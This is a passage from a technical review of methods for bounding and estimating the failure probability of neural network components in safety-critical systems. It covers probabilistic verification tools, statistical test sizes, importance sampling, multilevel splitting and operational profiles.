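Adding inputs slows the analysis for the same reason. Boetius and colleagues constructed a series of problems from US census data, with one to eight inputs, in which the tool had to check whether a network of only ten neurons treats men and women alike. The tool solved the problem with seven inputs in less than half an hour but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

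The method also requires an input distribution with a formula for the probability of any box. Many distributions qualify, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through a graph of conditional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the analyst can add a linear layer before the neural network to convert independent variables into correlated ones.

Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the probabilities, although they say the method could be extended to do so. These errors hardly matter for bounds of around 1%, but a proof of a bound near 10⁻⁹ would have to account for them.

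### Star sets and better-placed boxes

Tran and colleagues introduced probabilistic star sets in 2023 with a tool named ProbStar. The tool passes the whole set of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time, instead of cutting the input space into boxes. When a ReLU neuron could receive both positive and negative values, ProbStar splits the set in two, as in the one-neuron example. The network is linear within each piece, so the unsafe inputs in that piece are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. ProbStar estimates the probability that a Gaussian input satisfies them. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the tool discards pieces whose probability is below a chosen cut-off. It handles only ReLU networks, because other activation functions do not divide into linear pieces.

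Li and colleagues returned to boxes in 2026. Their boxes, called probabilistic hulls, are aligned with the Gaussian input distribution, which makes each box's probability easy to compute. In the one-neuron example, most of the work went into squares on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Li and colleagues try to place cuts along this boundary from the start.

To choose where to cut an undecided box, their tool runs the network on random inputs from the box and favours those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits them with a regression tree, a simple model that divides a space by a sequence of cuts parallel to the axes. The leaves of the tree become the new boxes, which a separate program, CROWN, checks by linear relaxation. The random inputs affect only where the cuts are made, so an unlucky sample wastes time but cannot invalidate the bounds.

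The table compares the two approaches on selected networks. The undecided probability is the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The rocket controllers land a simulated Falcon 9 first stage, and the property concerns how they correct a tilt.

| Network and property | Inputs | Neurons | Hulls: undecided probability (time) | Star sets: undecided probability (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 5 | 300 | 0.015 (47 s) | 0.063 (316 s) |
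| ACAS Xu 2-9 | 5 | 300 | 0.046 (249 s) | 0.120 (747 s) |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 5 | 300 | 0.076 (386 s) | 0.086 (465 s) |
| Rocket controller 1, left tilt | 9 | 100 | 0.079 (13 s) | 0.357 (117 s) |
| Rocket controller 0, right tilt | 9 | 100 | 0.652 (34 s) | 0.715 (141 s) |

The hulls gave a smaller gap in less time in all these cases. The times are for parallel computing, which favours the hulls because ProbStar cannot use a graphics processor, but the hulls were also faster without it. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on one of the rocket controllers and on ACAS Xu network 1-6, which also gave their tightest ACAS Xu result.

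The upper bound on failure probability matters most for a safety argument, and the hulls gave a lower upper bound than ProbStar for all nine ACAS Xu networks that Li and colleagues tested. ProbStar was better at demonstrating failures. For network 1-6, the hulls put the failure probability between 0 and 0.0153, and ProbStar put it between 0.0028 and 0.0663. If both tools are correct, the true value lies where these ranges overlap, between 0.0028 and 0.0153. Engineers can combine sound bounds in this way without any statistical correction.

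The gap of 0.65 for one of the rocket controllers makes its bounds almost useless. That controller's network has a third as many neurons as those in ACAS Xu but four more inputs. Li and colleagues stopped refining the rocket problems once no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻³, so a longer run would have tightened the bounds. They used a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu, but the probabilities of the undecided boxes still add up. A gap of 0.076 means that at least 7,600 boxes were undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode in the worst case.

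Li and colleagues also report that the branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues exceeded two hours on all nine networks. This seems to conflict with the useful bounds that Boetius and colleagues obtained within an hour, but Li and colleagues used a basic version that always cuts the longest side, and Boetius and colleagues found that a different rule works best. Li and colleagues also counted a run as finished only when every undecided box was below the cut-off. They give no bounds for the unfinished runs, although the method has valid bounds throughout a run. In a second experiment, on networks with a smooth activation function, they recorded the bounds after half an hour. The hulls gave a smaller gap in every case, but for two of the nine networks the difference was less than 0.003.

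### Splitting on the signs of neurons

The results above for boxes, hulls and star sets involve at most nine inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) addresses larger inputs by splitting on the signs of neurons, as in the one-neuron example. It also uses linear relaxation, so it does not have to determine the sign of every neuron. The method calculates bounds for the whole network, selects a neuron whose sign is uncertain, and creates one branch for each sign. It then recalculates the bounds in both branches and splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds. For ReLU networks, the process must end with an exact answer because there are finitely many neurons.

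The probability of a box is easy to calculate, but a branch defined by neuron signs is an irregular region bounded by many planes, and its probability has no convenient formula in hundreds of dimensions. Boetius and colleagues give this as the reason splitting on neurons is challenging in probabilistic verification. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples.

Each test case added Gaussian noise to an image that the network classifies correctly. The methods checked whether the network scores the right label above one randomly chosen wrong label with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the share of cases that each method decided within two minutes, with the average time. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, and the other splits the neurons for which this is expected to improve the bounds most.

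| Network | Inputs | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, by expected improvement | Splitting into boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 100% (0.25 s) | 100% (0.25 s) | 33% (80 s) |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 57% (65 s) | 20% (103 s) | 7% (112 s) |
| Small colour photographs, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 100% (7 s) | 83% (23 s) | 43% (68 s) |
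| Small colour photographs, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 13% (108 s) | 33% (85 s) | 0% (120 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% (64 s) | 48% (66 s) | 92% (15 s) |

Splitting on neurons is clearly better for images, and splitting into boxes is better for ACAS Xu. Neither version of BaB-prob decided more than a third of the cases for the convolutional network in the table, and convolutional networks are the type closest to the detectors used in cars and aircraft. Wang and Tsiotras also tested PROVEN, an older method that uses linear relaxation without splitting. It took at most 0.05 seconds for each of the digit and photograph networks, but decided only 7% of the cases for the largest digit network.

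They do not report how tight the bounds were. A decided case establishes only on which side of 0.95 the probability lies.

The method is sound in theory, but the published results are statistical guarantees because they rely on random samples. Wang and Tsiotras calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the decided cases. Their calculation uses estimated branch probabilities in place of the true ones, and it does not appear to account for the tool checking its estimates repeatedly and stopping when they look conclusive. The real confidence may therefore be somewhat lower.

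Sampling also removes much of the reason for using analysis. By Hoeffding's inequality, running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image would estimate the probability to within about 0.007 with 99.99% confidence, whatever the network's size or structure. That would settle most questions about a threshold of 0.95. Wang and Tsiotras got the reference answers from a sampling tool when they checked their method on small networks. Splitting on neurons would have a clear advantage over direct sampling only if the branch probabilities could be calculated or bounded without samples.

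### Camera images and realistic input distributions

Cutting each pixel's range in half once would divide the input space of a 784-pixel image into 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. A tool does not have to examine all of them, but box splitting still runs out of time quickly, as its low success rates in the table show. Vehicle camera images have far more pixels. Memory is also a limit. Wang and Tsiotras left out some standard benchmark networks because the networks did not fit on the graphics processor or contained unsupported layer types.

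The analysis also needs an input distribution, which a faster computer would not provide. For the No Entry sign detector, this distribution covers every image the camera could take while the aircraft approaches a sign, with the correct frequencies of glare, rain and dirt on the lens, and nobody can write down a formula for it. ACAS Xu is easier because its inputs are a few physical quantities, but the uniform and Gaussian distributions in the experiments are still convenient assumptions rather than measurements of air traffic.

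Researchers therefore usually analyse image networks only under small disturbances of a single image, because they can choose the distribution of those disturbances. The disturbances can be very small. For the digit networks, Wang and Tsiotras chose noise that stays within 0.02 of the original image with a probability of 99.7%. If this is the Euclidean distance and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.0007 per pixel, or roughly a sixth of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image.

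A result about imperceptible noise on one image does not show how often the network misses signs in low sun. The threshold of 0.95 could be strict enough, since a network that errs on 5% of images could be good enough if, as in Pai's derivation, a miss rate of 12.4% per image is acceptable.

An engineer could repeat the analysis on thousands of images from real approaches and average the results. The images would then be a sample, so the overall figure would be a statistical guarantee, subject to the same independence requirements as ordinary testing.

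Truncating the input distribution can also leave out more probability than a requirement allows. Wang and Tsiotras's method assumes bounded inputs, so in their check on small networks they truncated the Gaussian to the region that holds 99.7% of its probability. The remaining 0.3% is 15 times the allowed probability of overlooking a sign, 2 × 10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues start from a region with a probability above 99.999%, and their bounds remain valid because they count everything outside it as undecided. But the region would have to be larger if the allowed probability were 10⁻⁷.

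### Rare failures

Meel and colleagues argue for approximate counting on the grounds that exact analysis takes too long and random sampling cannot give useful guarantees about rare events. The objection to sampling still holds for tests drawn directly from the input distribution. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁷, testers need about 30 million independent tests without a failure.

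The objection to analysis is weaker than it was in 2019, at least for networks with about five inputs. Among the ACAS Xu networks that Boetius and colleagues tested, the gap narrowed fastest for the one with the lowest violation rate, 0.15%, shrinking sevenfold between one minute and one hour. This is probably because a small unsafe region has a small boundary, so fewer boxes straddle it. If this holds more generally, analysis could be most useful for rare failures, which sampling handles worst.

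One network is weak evidence for this. The lowest upper bound in the results above is 0.29%, and it applies to inputs spread evenly over one region. To compare it with a failure budget per flight hour, an engineer would need to know how often aircraft enter that region and how many times the network gives advice while they are there.

The 2025 results do not overcome either objection for image networks. BaB-prob handles inputs of this size by estimating branch probabilities from samples, and 100,000 samples per branch are too few to resolve a probability of 10⁻⁷. A proved bound is therefore realistic for a small controller with a few physical inputs, where it can also support an analysis of the whole control loop. For a network that processes camera images, engineers have to estimate the probability of failure in use from tests, using tools such as PROVERO or simpler sampling methods.

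## Estimating failure probability by testing

Testing works for networks of any size, because testers only have to supply inputs and check outputs, but the number of tests required limits what it can establish. Ordinary testing can support a failure budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, like the one for the No Entry sign component, but not one of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of tests by stopping early when the answer is clear and by concentrating on situations where failures are likely.

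### How many tests a failure budget needs

The reasoning by which 3,000 failure-free tests support a limit of 0.001 works for any budget *p* per encounter. For 95% confidence, testers choose the number of independent encounters *n* so that a component exactly at the budget would pass only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁴, this gives about 15,000 encounters. For the No Entry sign component, each encounter is a separate approach to a sign.

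If the component fails once, the testers can still support the claim that it meets the same failure budget, but they need more encounters because the calculation adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none. The table covers larger numbers of failures and shows how often a component with half the permitted failure probability would pass.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed for 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the true probability is 10⁻⁴ |
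|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 32% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% |

The failure-free test is the shortest, but it rejects most components that are twice as good as they need to be. To have a reasonable chance of passing, a developer needs either a component roughly ten times better than the budget requires or a longer test that allows some failures.

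Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they plan for 15,000 encounters, see one failure, and extend the test to 23,700 in the hope of seeing no more. A component whose failure probability is exactly equal to the budget then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Repairing the component after a failure causes a bigger problem, because the count of successful encounters then has to start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures seems able to give confidence in the repair. This applies even more strongly to a network, because retraining it on the failed case can change its output on any other input.

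Testers may also want to use one set of results to choose among several claims, such as different visibility limits for the detector. Each additional claim adds another chance of error. The simplest correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of claims. For ten claims, this raises the failure-free requirement from 15,000 encounters to about 26,500 for each claim. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic verification of black-box systems*, develops a procedure for this kind of problem that uses a single, sufficiently large sample to select specifications from a class fixed in advance. With high probability, the selected specifications describe the system correctly.

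### Failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same rule requires 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without failure, or about 342,000 years. The problem is similar for cars. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the accident rate of human drivers at around 1.5 per 10⁸ miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, testers would have to drive it about 200 million miles without an accident.

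Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot demonstrate such rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. The system's mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

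Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with degrees of belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that software survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The observer should therefore give even odds that the software will run for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours of successful testing, the probability of surviving another 10⁹ hours is one in a million. The observer has to see 10⁹ hours without failure before the median time to failure is 10⁹ hours.

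Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at the required rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement would be hard to defend.

### Attempts to avoid the long test

Developers can claim a low failure rate without observing it by extrapolating from debugging. They record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, fit a curve, and use it to predict the rate after the next repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008. Their fitted curve predicted that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Data from Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns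 at modest levels of reliability. For one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure by a factor of only 3.7.

Evidence from outside the test, such as a developer's record on earlier projects, provides only limited help. If a method has succeeded on all ten previous projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds on the next is 11/12. A one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is far too high when the target is 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an engineer can combine such a record with a long failure-free test, but the combined evidence still falls short, often by several orders of magnitude.

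Running tests faster than real time is more promising. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, test time is proportional to the number of inputs the system receives per hour. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, but a system that receives one input per day needs 1.3 years. They considered such slow systems outside the scope of real-time control, since flight control software typically receives at least ten inputs per second.

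Protection systems that act only on demand, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, fit this exception better. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) address the probability that a digital safety system fails on demand. The requirements can still be severe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) cite a proposed British reactor whose protection system may fail on at most one demand in 10⁹. To support that limit, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ simulated demands without failure. At 0.1 seconds per demand, a thousand computers would finish the test in less than four days.

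The computing is therefore feasible in some cases, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then matter more than the sample size. The test equipment may not reproduce the demands correctly, or the test oracle, which decides whether each response was right, may accept a wrong one. If such a mistake affects all three billion tests, their success does not rule it out.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the lowest failure probability that can credibly be claimed depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing, so it differs between systems and changes over time. They reject the fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, that engineers often attribute to the 1993 paper. They also disagree with people who use their argument to defend certification without numbers. If an analysis shows that there is little reason to be confident in a system before it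 enters service, they consider that result useful.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding integrity level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Alternatively, for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence that the software has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. A 99% probability that the software is fault-free could support a stronger reliability claim than any feasible amount of testing. This approach could help with a small controller if a verification tool can prove that no input in its range violates the property being checked, but it is unlikely to help with a camera-based detector, which normally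 has residual errors.

### A test that stops when the answer is clear

A fixed sample size wastes effort when the component is much better or much worse than the requirement, as is often the case. PROVERO, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, starts with small tests that can settle only clear cases and moves to larger ones if the result is still unclear. Besides the error probability δ, the tester chooses a threshold θ and a margin η. The right answer is "yes" if the true failure probability is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if the probability is between these values.

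Each test compares two values, θ₁ and θ₂, and needs

$$N = \frac{\left(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\right)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta'}$$

independent samples, where δ′ is the error probability allowed for that test. The further apart the two values are, the fewer samples the test needs.

Pai's limits for missed images can serve as an example, with θ = 0.1, θ + η = 0.124 and δ = 0.01. The steps are:

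1. **Share out the error probability.** The procedure can run at most ten tests with these settings, so each may err with a probability of roughly 0.001.
2. **Look for an easy "yes".** The tool compares 0 with 0.1, using 139 images. It stops with "yes" if the network misses the sign in none of them.
3. **Look for an easy "no".** It compares 0.124 with 1, using about 37 new images, and stops with "no" if the network misses the sign in more than 39% of them.
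4. **Narrow both comparisons.** The tool halves each interval by moving its outer end towards the threshold. The next "yes" test compares 0.05 with 0.1 and takes about 1,930 images.
5. **Run a final test.** If both intervals shrink to the width of the margin without an answer, the tool compares 0.1 with 0.124 directly, using about 13,200 images.

A network that misses the sign in 5% of images would almost always get a "yes" after about 2,100 images. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the procedure will probably run all ten tests and use about 42,000 images. A single test of fixed size would need about 16,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, so early stopping can increase the number of images needed in close cases.

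Dividing δ among the tests keeps the guarantee valid when testers check the data repeatedly. The testers who extended their failure-free test from 15,000 to 23,700 encounters did not adjust for repeated checks.

Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million internal units. They tested the classifiers on randomly disturbed versions of individual images. On the larger networks, PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image and gave an answer in more than 98% of cases. ERAN, a tool for proving that no disturbance changes the label, timed out on all of these networks.

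Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs 27 to 687 times fewer samples, depending on the settings, but they compare it with a very loose formula for the sample size. The largest reduction was at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, where PROVERO averaged 80,424 samples per image. By the exact binomial formula, a single test of about 10,600 samples that accepts up to four violations gives the same guarantees. Early stopping is a sound idea, but these figures do not show that PROVERO needs fewer samples than a well-designed conventional test.

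The failure-free rule also applies to procedures of this type. Whatever stopping rule they use, testers who draw inputs from the operational profile need at least 3/*p* of them to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*. To use fewer, they have to draw inputs from a different distribution.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that fog occurs on 1 drive in 1,000, and that a detector fails on 10% of foggy drives and never on clear ones. Its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴ per drive. When testers estimate a probability μ from *n* random drives, the standard error relative to μ is

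$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}$$

A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about a million drives, and in about 999,000 of them the weather is clear and the testers learn nothing. If they test only in fog, the failure probability to estimate is 0.1, and 900 drives give the same relative standard error. They then multiply the estimate by 0.001, the frequency of fog, to get the overall failure probability.

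That calculation treats the frequency of fog as known. If fog occurs on 1 drive in 500, the true failure probability is twice the estimate, and testing more foggy drives would not reveal the mistake. A million ordinary drives would have included fog at about its true frequency. The testers could estimate the frequency from weather records, but they would need about 100,000 recorded drives for a relative standard error of 10%. Combined with the error from the 900 tests, the total is about 14%.

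Importance sampling is the general form of this method. Testers draw situations *x* from a distribution *q*, called the proposal, which produces failures more often than the operational profile *p*. They correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)$$

For example, if half of the test drives are foggy, a failure in fog has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,800 drives, 900 of them foggy, the testers expect 90 failures, and the estimate is 90 × 0.002/1,800 = 10⁻⁴. The formula gives the right answer on average as long as *q* is above zero wherever a failure can occur under *p*.

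The ideal proposal distribution would generate only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Nobody can write it down, because that requires knowing where all the failures are. Adaptive methods therefore start with a rough proposal and use the test results to improve it.

The difficulty grows when a failure develops over many time steps, since the testers have to choose disturbances such as sensor noise at every step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a small neural network to propose the next disturbance from the system's current state. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step:

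$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *d* describes how likely the disturbance *x*ₜ is in real operation when the system is in state *s*ₜ. During training, the method gives partial credit to runs that come close to failure, because a new proposal may produce no failures to learn from.

Delecki and colleagues tested their method on four systems and report more accurate estimates than those from plain sampling and other importance samplers. In one example, where a rule-based controller balances a pendulum, none of 200 ordinary simulations ended in failure, but 200 simulations from the trained proposal included failures on both sides. The estimate still depends on *d*, which engineers typically derive from real-world data or expert knowledge. A wrong distribution of sensor noise would distort the result just as a wrong frequency of fog does.

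*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses several proposals at once so that they can cover separate groups of failures. The method estimated probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ with fairly small errors, and its advantage over two competing methods grew as failures became rarer. The evidence comes from numerical examples rather than tests of a learned component in a vehicle. Such examples are good for checking accuracy when another method can provide the right answer, but they do not show whether this method would find every kind of failure in a real detector.

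### Multilevel splitting

Some failures are rare because several unlikely things have to happen in succession. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of each stage separately. For automatic braking, the stages could be successively shorter predicted times to collision. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the fixed-level version:

1. Choose a measure of how close the system is to failure, and a series of levels that ends in failure.
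2. Run *M* simulations from the start. Whenever one reaches the first level, save the complete state of the simulator.
3. Start *M* new simulations from the saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and count how many reach the next level.
4. Repeat until the last level, then multiply the fractions that succeeded at each stage.

If *S*ₖ of the *M* simulations succeed at stage *k*, the estimate is

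$$\hat{p} = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{S_k}{M}$$

If each of five stages has a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 simulations per stage, or 5,000 in total, the relative standard error is about 21% under ideal conditions. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million simulations for the same precision.

In practice, simulations that start from the same saved state are not fully independent, so the error is larger. The method also needs randomness after the restart, because a deterministic simulator would repeat the original run.

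*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) identifies the choice of level thresholds as a strong influence on efficiency. The measure of closeness to failure also matters. If a detector suddenly loses a clearly visible pedestrian, the predicted time to collision may not indicate danger until it is too late to brake. Splitting would then concentrate testing on near misses unrelated to this failure.

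A single image has no sequence of events, but testers can define levels by how close the network is to choosing a wrong label. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* used splitting this way on perturbed images. Baluta and colleagues object that this method, unlike PROVERO, does not give a guarantee at a confidence level the user chooses.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose disturbances step by step in a simulator. The reward is higher for runs that end in failure and for disturbances that are likely in real operation. If the reward did not depend on likelihood, the program could cause a collision by having a pedestrian sprint into the car, and developers would learn little about their detector.

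*Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) lists finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate as separate aims. If the most likely sequence of events that leads to a crash has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and another 10,000 sequences each have a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total probability of a crash is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times that of the most likely sequence alone. Repeatedly running a search for the most likely failure and counting crashes does not give the failure rate either, because the search program is trained to cause crashes and the count reflects how well it has learned to do so.

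Delecki and colleagues add that such searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored. They are still useful for debugging, and a failure they find can be a starting point for an importance sampler.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the boundary between success and failure instead of a single worst case. It tests a robot's control policy under different fixed settings, concentrates further tests near the boundary, and fits a statistical model of the risk at each setting. Engineers can use the model to restrict where the robot operates. To estimate a failure rate, they would also need to know how often each setting occurs in use.

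### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

The fog calculation assumed that the detector never fails in clear weather. If it actually fails on 1 clear drive in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual vehicle, the true failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the original figure. Testers who drive only in fog will still report 10⁻⁴ with a relative standard error of 10%, and their data will contain no sign of the clear-weather failures.

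Including clear drives in the sample does not necessarily help. With 900 foggy and 900 clear drives, there is about a 91% chance that no clear drive fails, in which case the testers again report about 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of about 10%, and a conventional 95% interval excludes the true value. If one clear drive fails, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, six times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but a project usually runs it once, and the most likely result is an underestimate with a misleadingly small standard error.

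*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this result. An importance sampler must cover every separate part of the failure region, and each part has its own most likely points. If the proposal misses a part, the estimate is systematically too low, while the error calculated from the sample is likely to look small. Arief and colleagues warn that standard diagnostic checks may not detect this.

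After 900 clear drives without failure, the failure-free rule lets testers say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in clear weather is below 0.33%, which is more than 30 times their estimate for all weather. They would need about 30,000 clear drives without failure to lower this limit to 10⁻⁴. The reduction from a million drives to 900 therefore came mostly from assuming that clear weather was safe, which the test did not check.

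Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. They first collect examples of failures and successes, then train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the failures and possibly some successes. An importance sampler estimates the probability of this region. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the bound is loose, but the error is still towards overestimating the failure probability.

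The guarantee that the region contains every failure depends on orthogonal monotonicity, which means that increasing any input variable never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for fog density and the car's speed. It does not hold for the height of the sun, since a low sun can blind a camera while a higher one does not, and darkness causes other failures. The condition has no useful meaning for the individual pixels of an image.

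## From test results to reliability in operation

A test estimates the failure probability in use only if testers draw the inputs from the operational profile or correct for any mismatch with it. Developers rarely collect data to match that profile. They usually gather similar amounts of data for every category because they want the network to perform well on all of them (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

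The table shows the effect for an invented component with the same failure rates throughout.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of test set | Share of use | Share of use with more fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 33.3% | 95% | 93.1% |
| Rain | 0.01 | 33.3% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Fog | 0.1 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | 3.7% | 0.15% | 0.34% |

The component fails on 3.7% of the test set but on only 0.15% of inputs in use. If fog becomes more common, failures in use more than double. A test set recorded entirely in clear weather would underestimate the failure rate in use, giving 0.1%.

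Testers who know each condition's share of use can estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying each condition's failure rate by its share and adding the results. This estimate is imprecise if the test set has the same number of images for each condition. With 1,000 images per condition, testers expect only one failure in clear weather, yet clear weather accounts for most of the overall rate. The standard error is therefore about 0.1 percentage points on an estimate of 0.15%.

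Test sets full of difficult cases, like adaptive stress testing, are useful for finding faults, but the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures per year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Searches for adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a network gets wrong) have the same problem. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that a search that ignores the operational profile may waste effort on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

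### Obtaining an operational profile

Engineers first have to decide which conditions to distinguish. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives them from a hazard analysis of an automated parking system. The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and traces its causes through a fault tree to conditions such as rain, fog, lighting, sun angle and speed. The paper then divides each condition into measurable classes. Fog, for example, has five, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres.

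The next step is to find out how often each class occurs. Dong and colleagues suggest using records from similar products, which experts can rescale for the new application, and filling gaps with data from simulators or generative models. They consider the task manageable because nobody has to label these data by hand. They also propose updating the profile during operation and watching for sudden changes.

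Sampling error in such a profile may have little effect on the overall failure rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 recorded scenes are foggy. The 95% interval for the share of fog then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is wide relative to the estimate of 0.1%, but the overall failure rate in the example stays between 0.149% and 0.162%. This calculation assumes that the ten scenes are independent, but they may all come from one morning.

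A systematic difference between the records and future use is more serious, for example if the records come from a region with less fog. When the frequencies are hard to justify, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If the share of fog could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the component would fail on 0.15% to 0.34% of inputs. A failure budget of 0.2% falls inside that range, so further tests of the component would not settle whether it is met. The engineers would need better weather data or a restriction on driving in fog.

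### Dong and colleagues: testing around each data point

The model by Dong and colleagues applies the same weighted sum to very small regions of the input space, called cells. Its inputs are a trained classifier, labelled data, and data that represent the operational profile. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier errs on an input from that cell, the overall probability of misclassification is

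$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i$$

The output is an estimate of λ with an upper confidence limit. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a unit square:

1. **Divide the square into cells.** The smallest distance between two points with different labels is 0.004013, so they choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells. They assume that all inputs in a cell this small have the same correct label.
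2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** Kernel density estimation replaces every recorded point with a smooth hill and adds the hills up. The height at the centre of a cell gives the cell's probability.
3. **Estimate the failure rate in each cell.** The method runs the network on random inputs spread evenly over the cell and compares the outputs with the label of the data in it. If the cell contains no data, the method uses the label that the network itself outputs most often there. If it contains conflicting labels, the failure rate counts as 1.
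4. **Combine the cells.** The method adds up the products and calculates the variance, assuming that the errors in all these estimates are independent.

They repeated the procedure on two other synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Error rate on the test set | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
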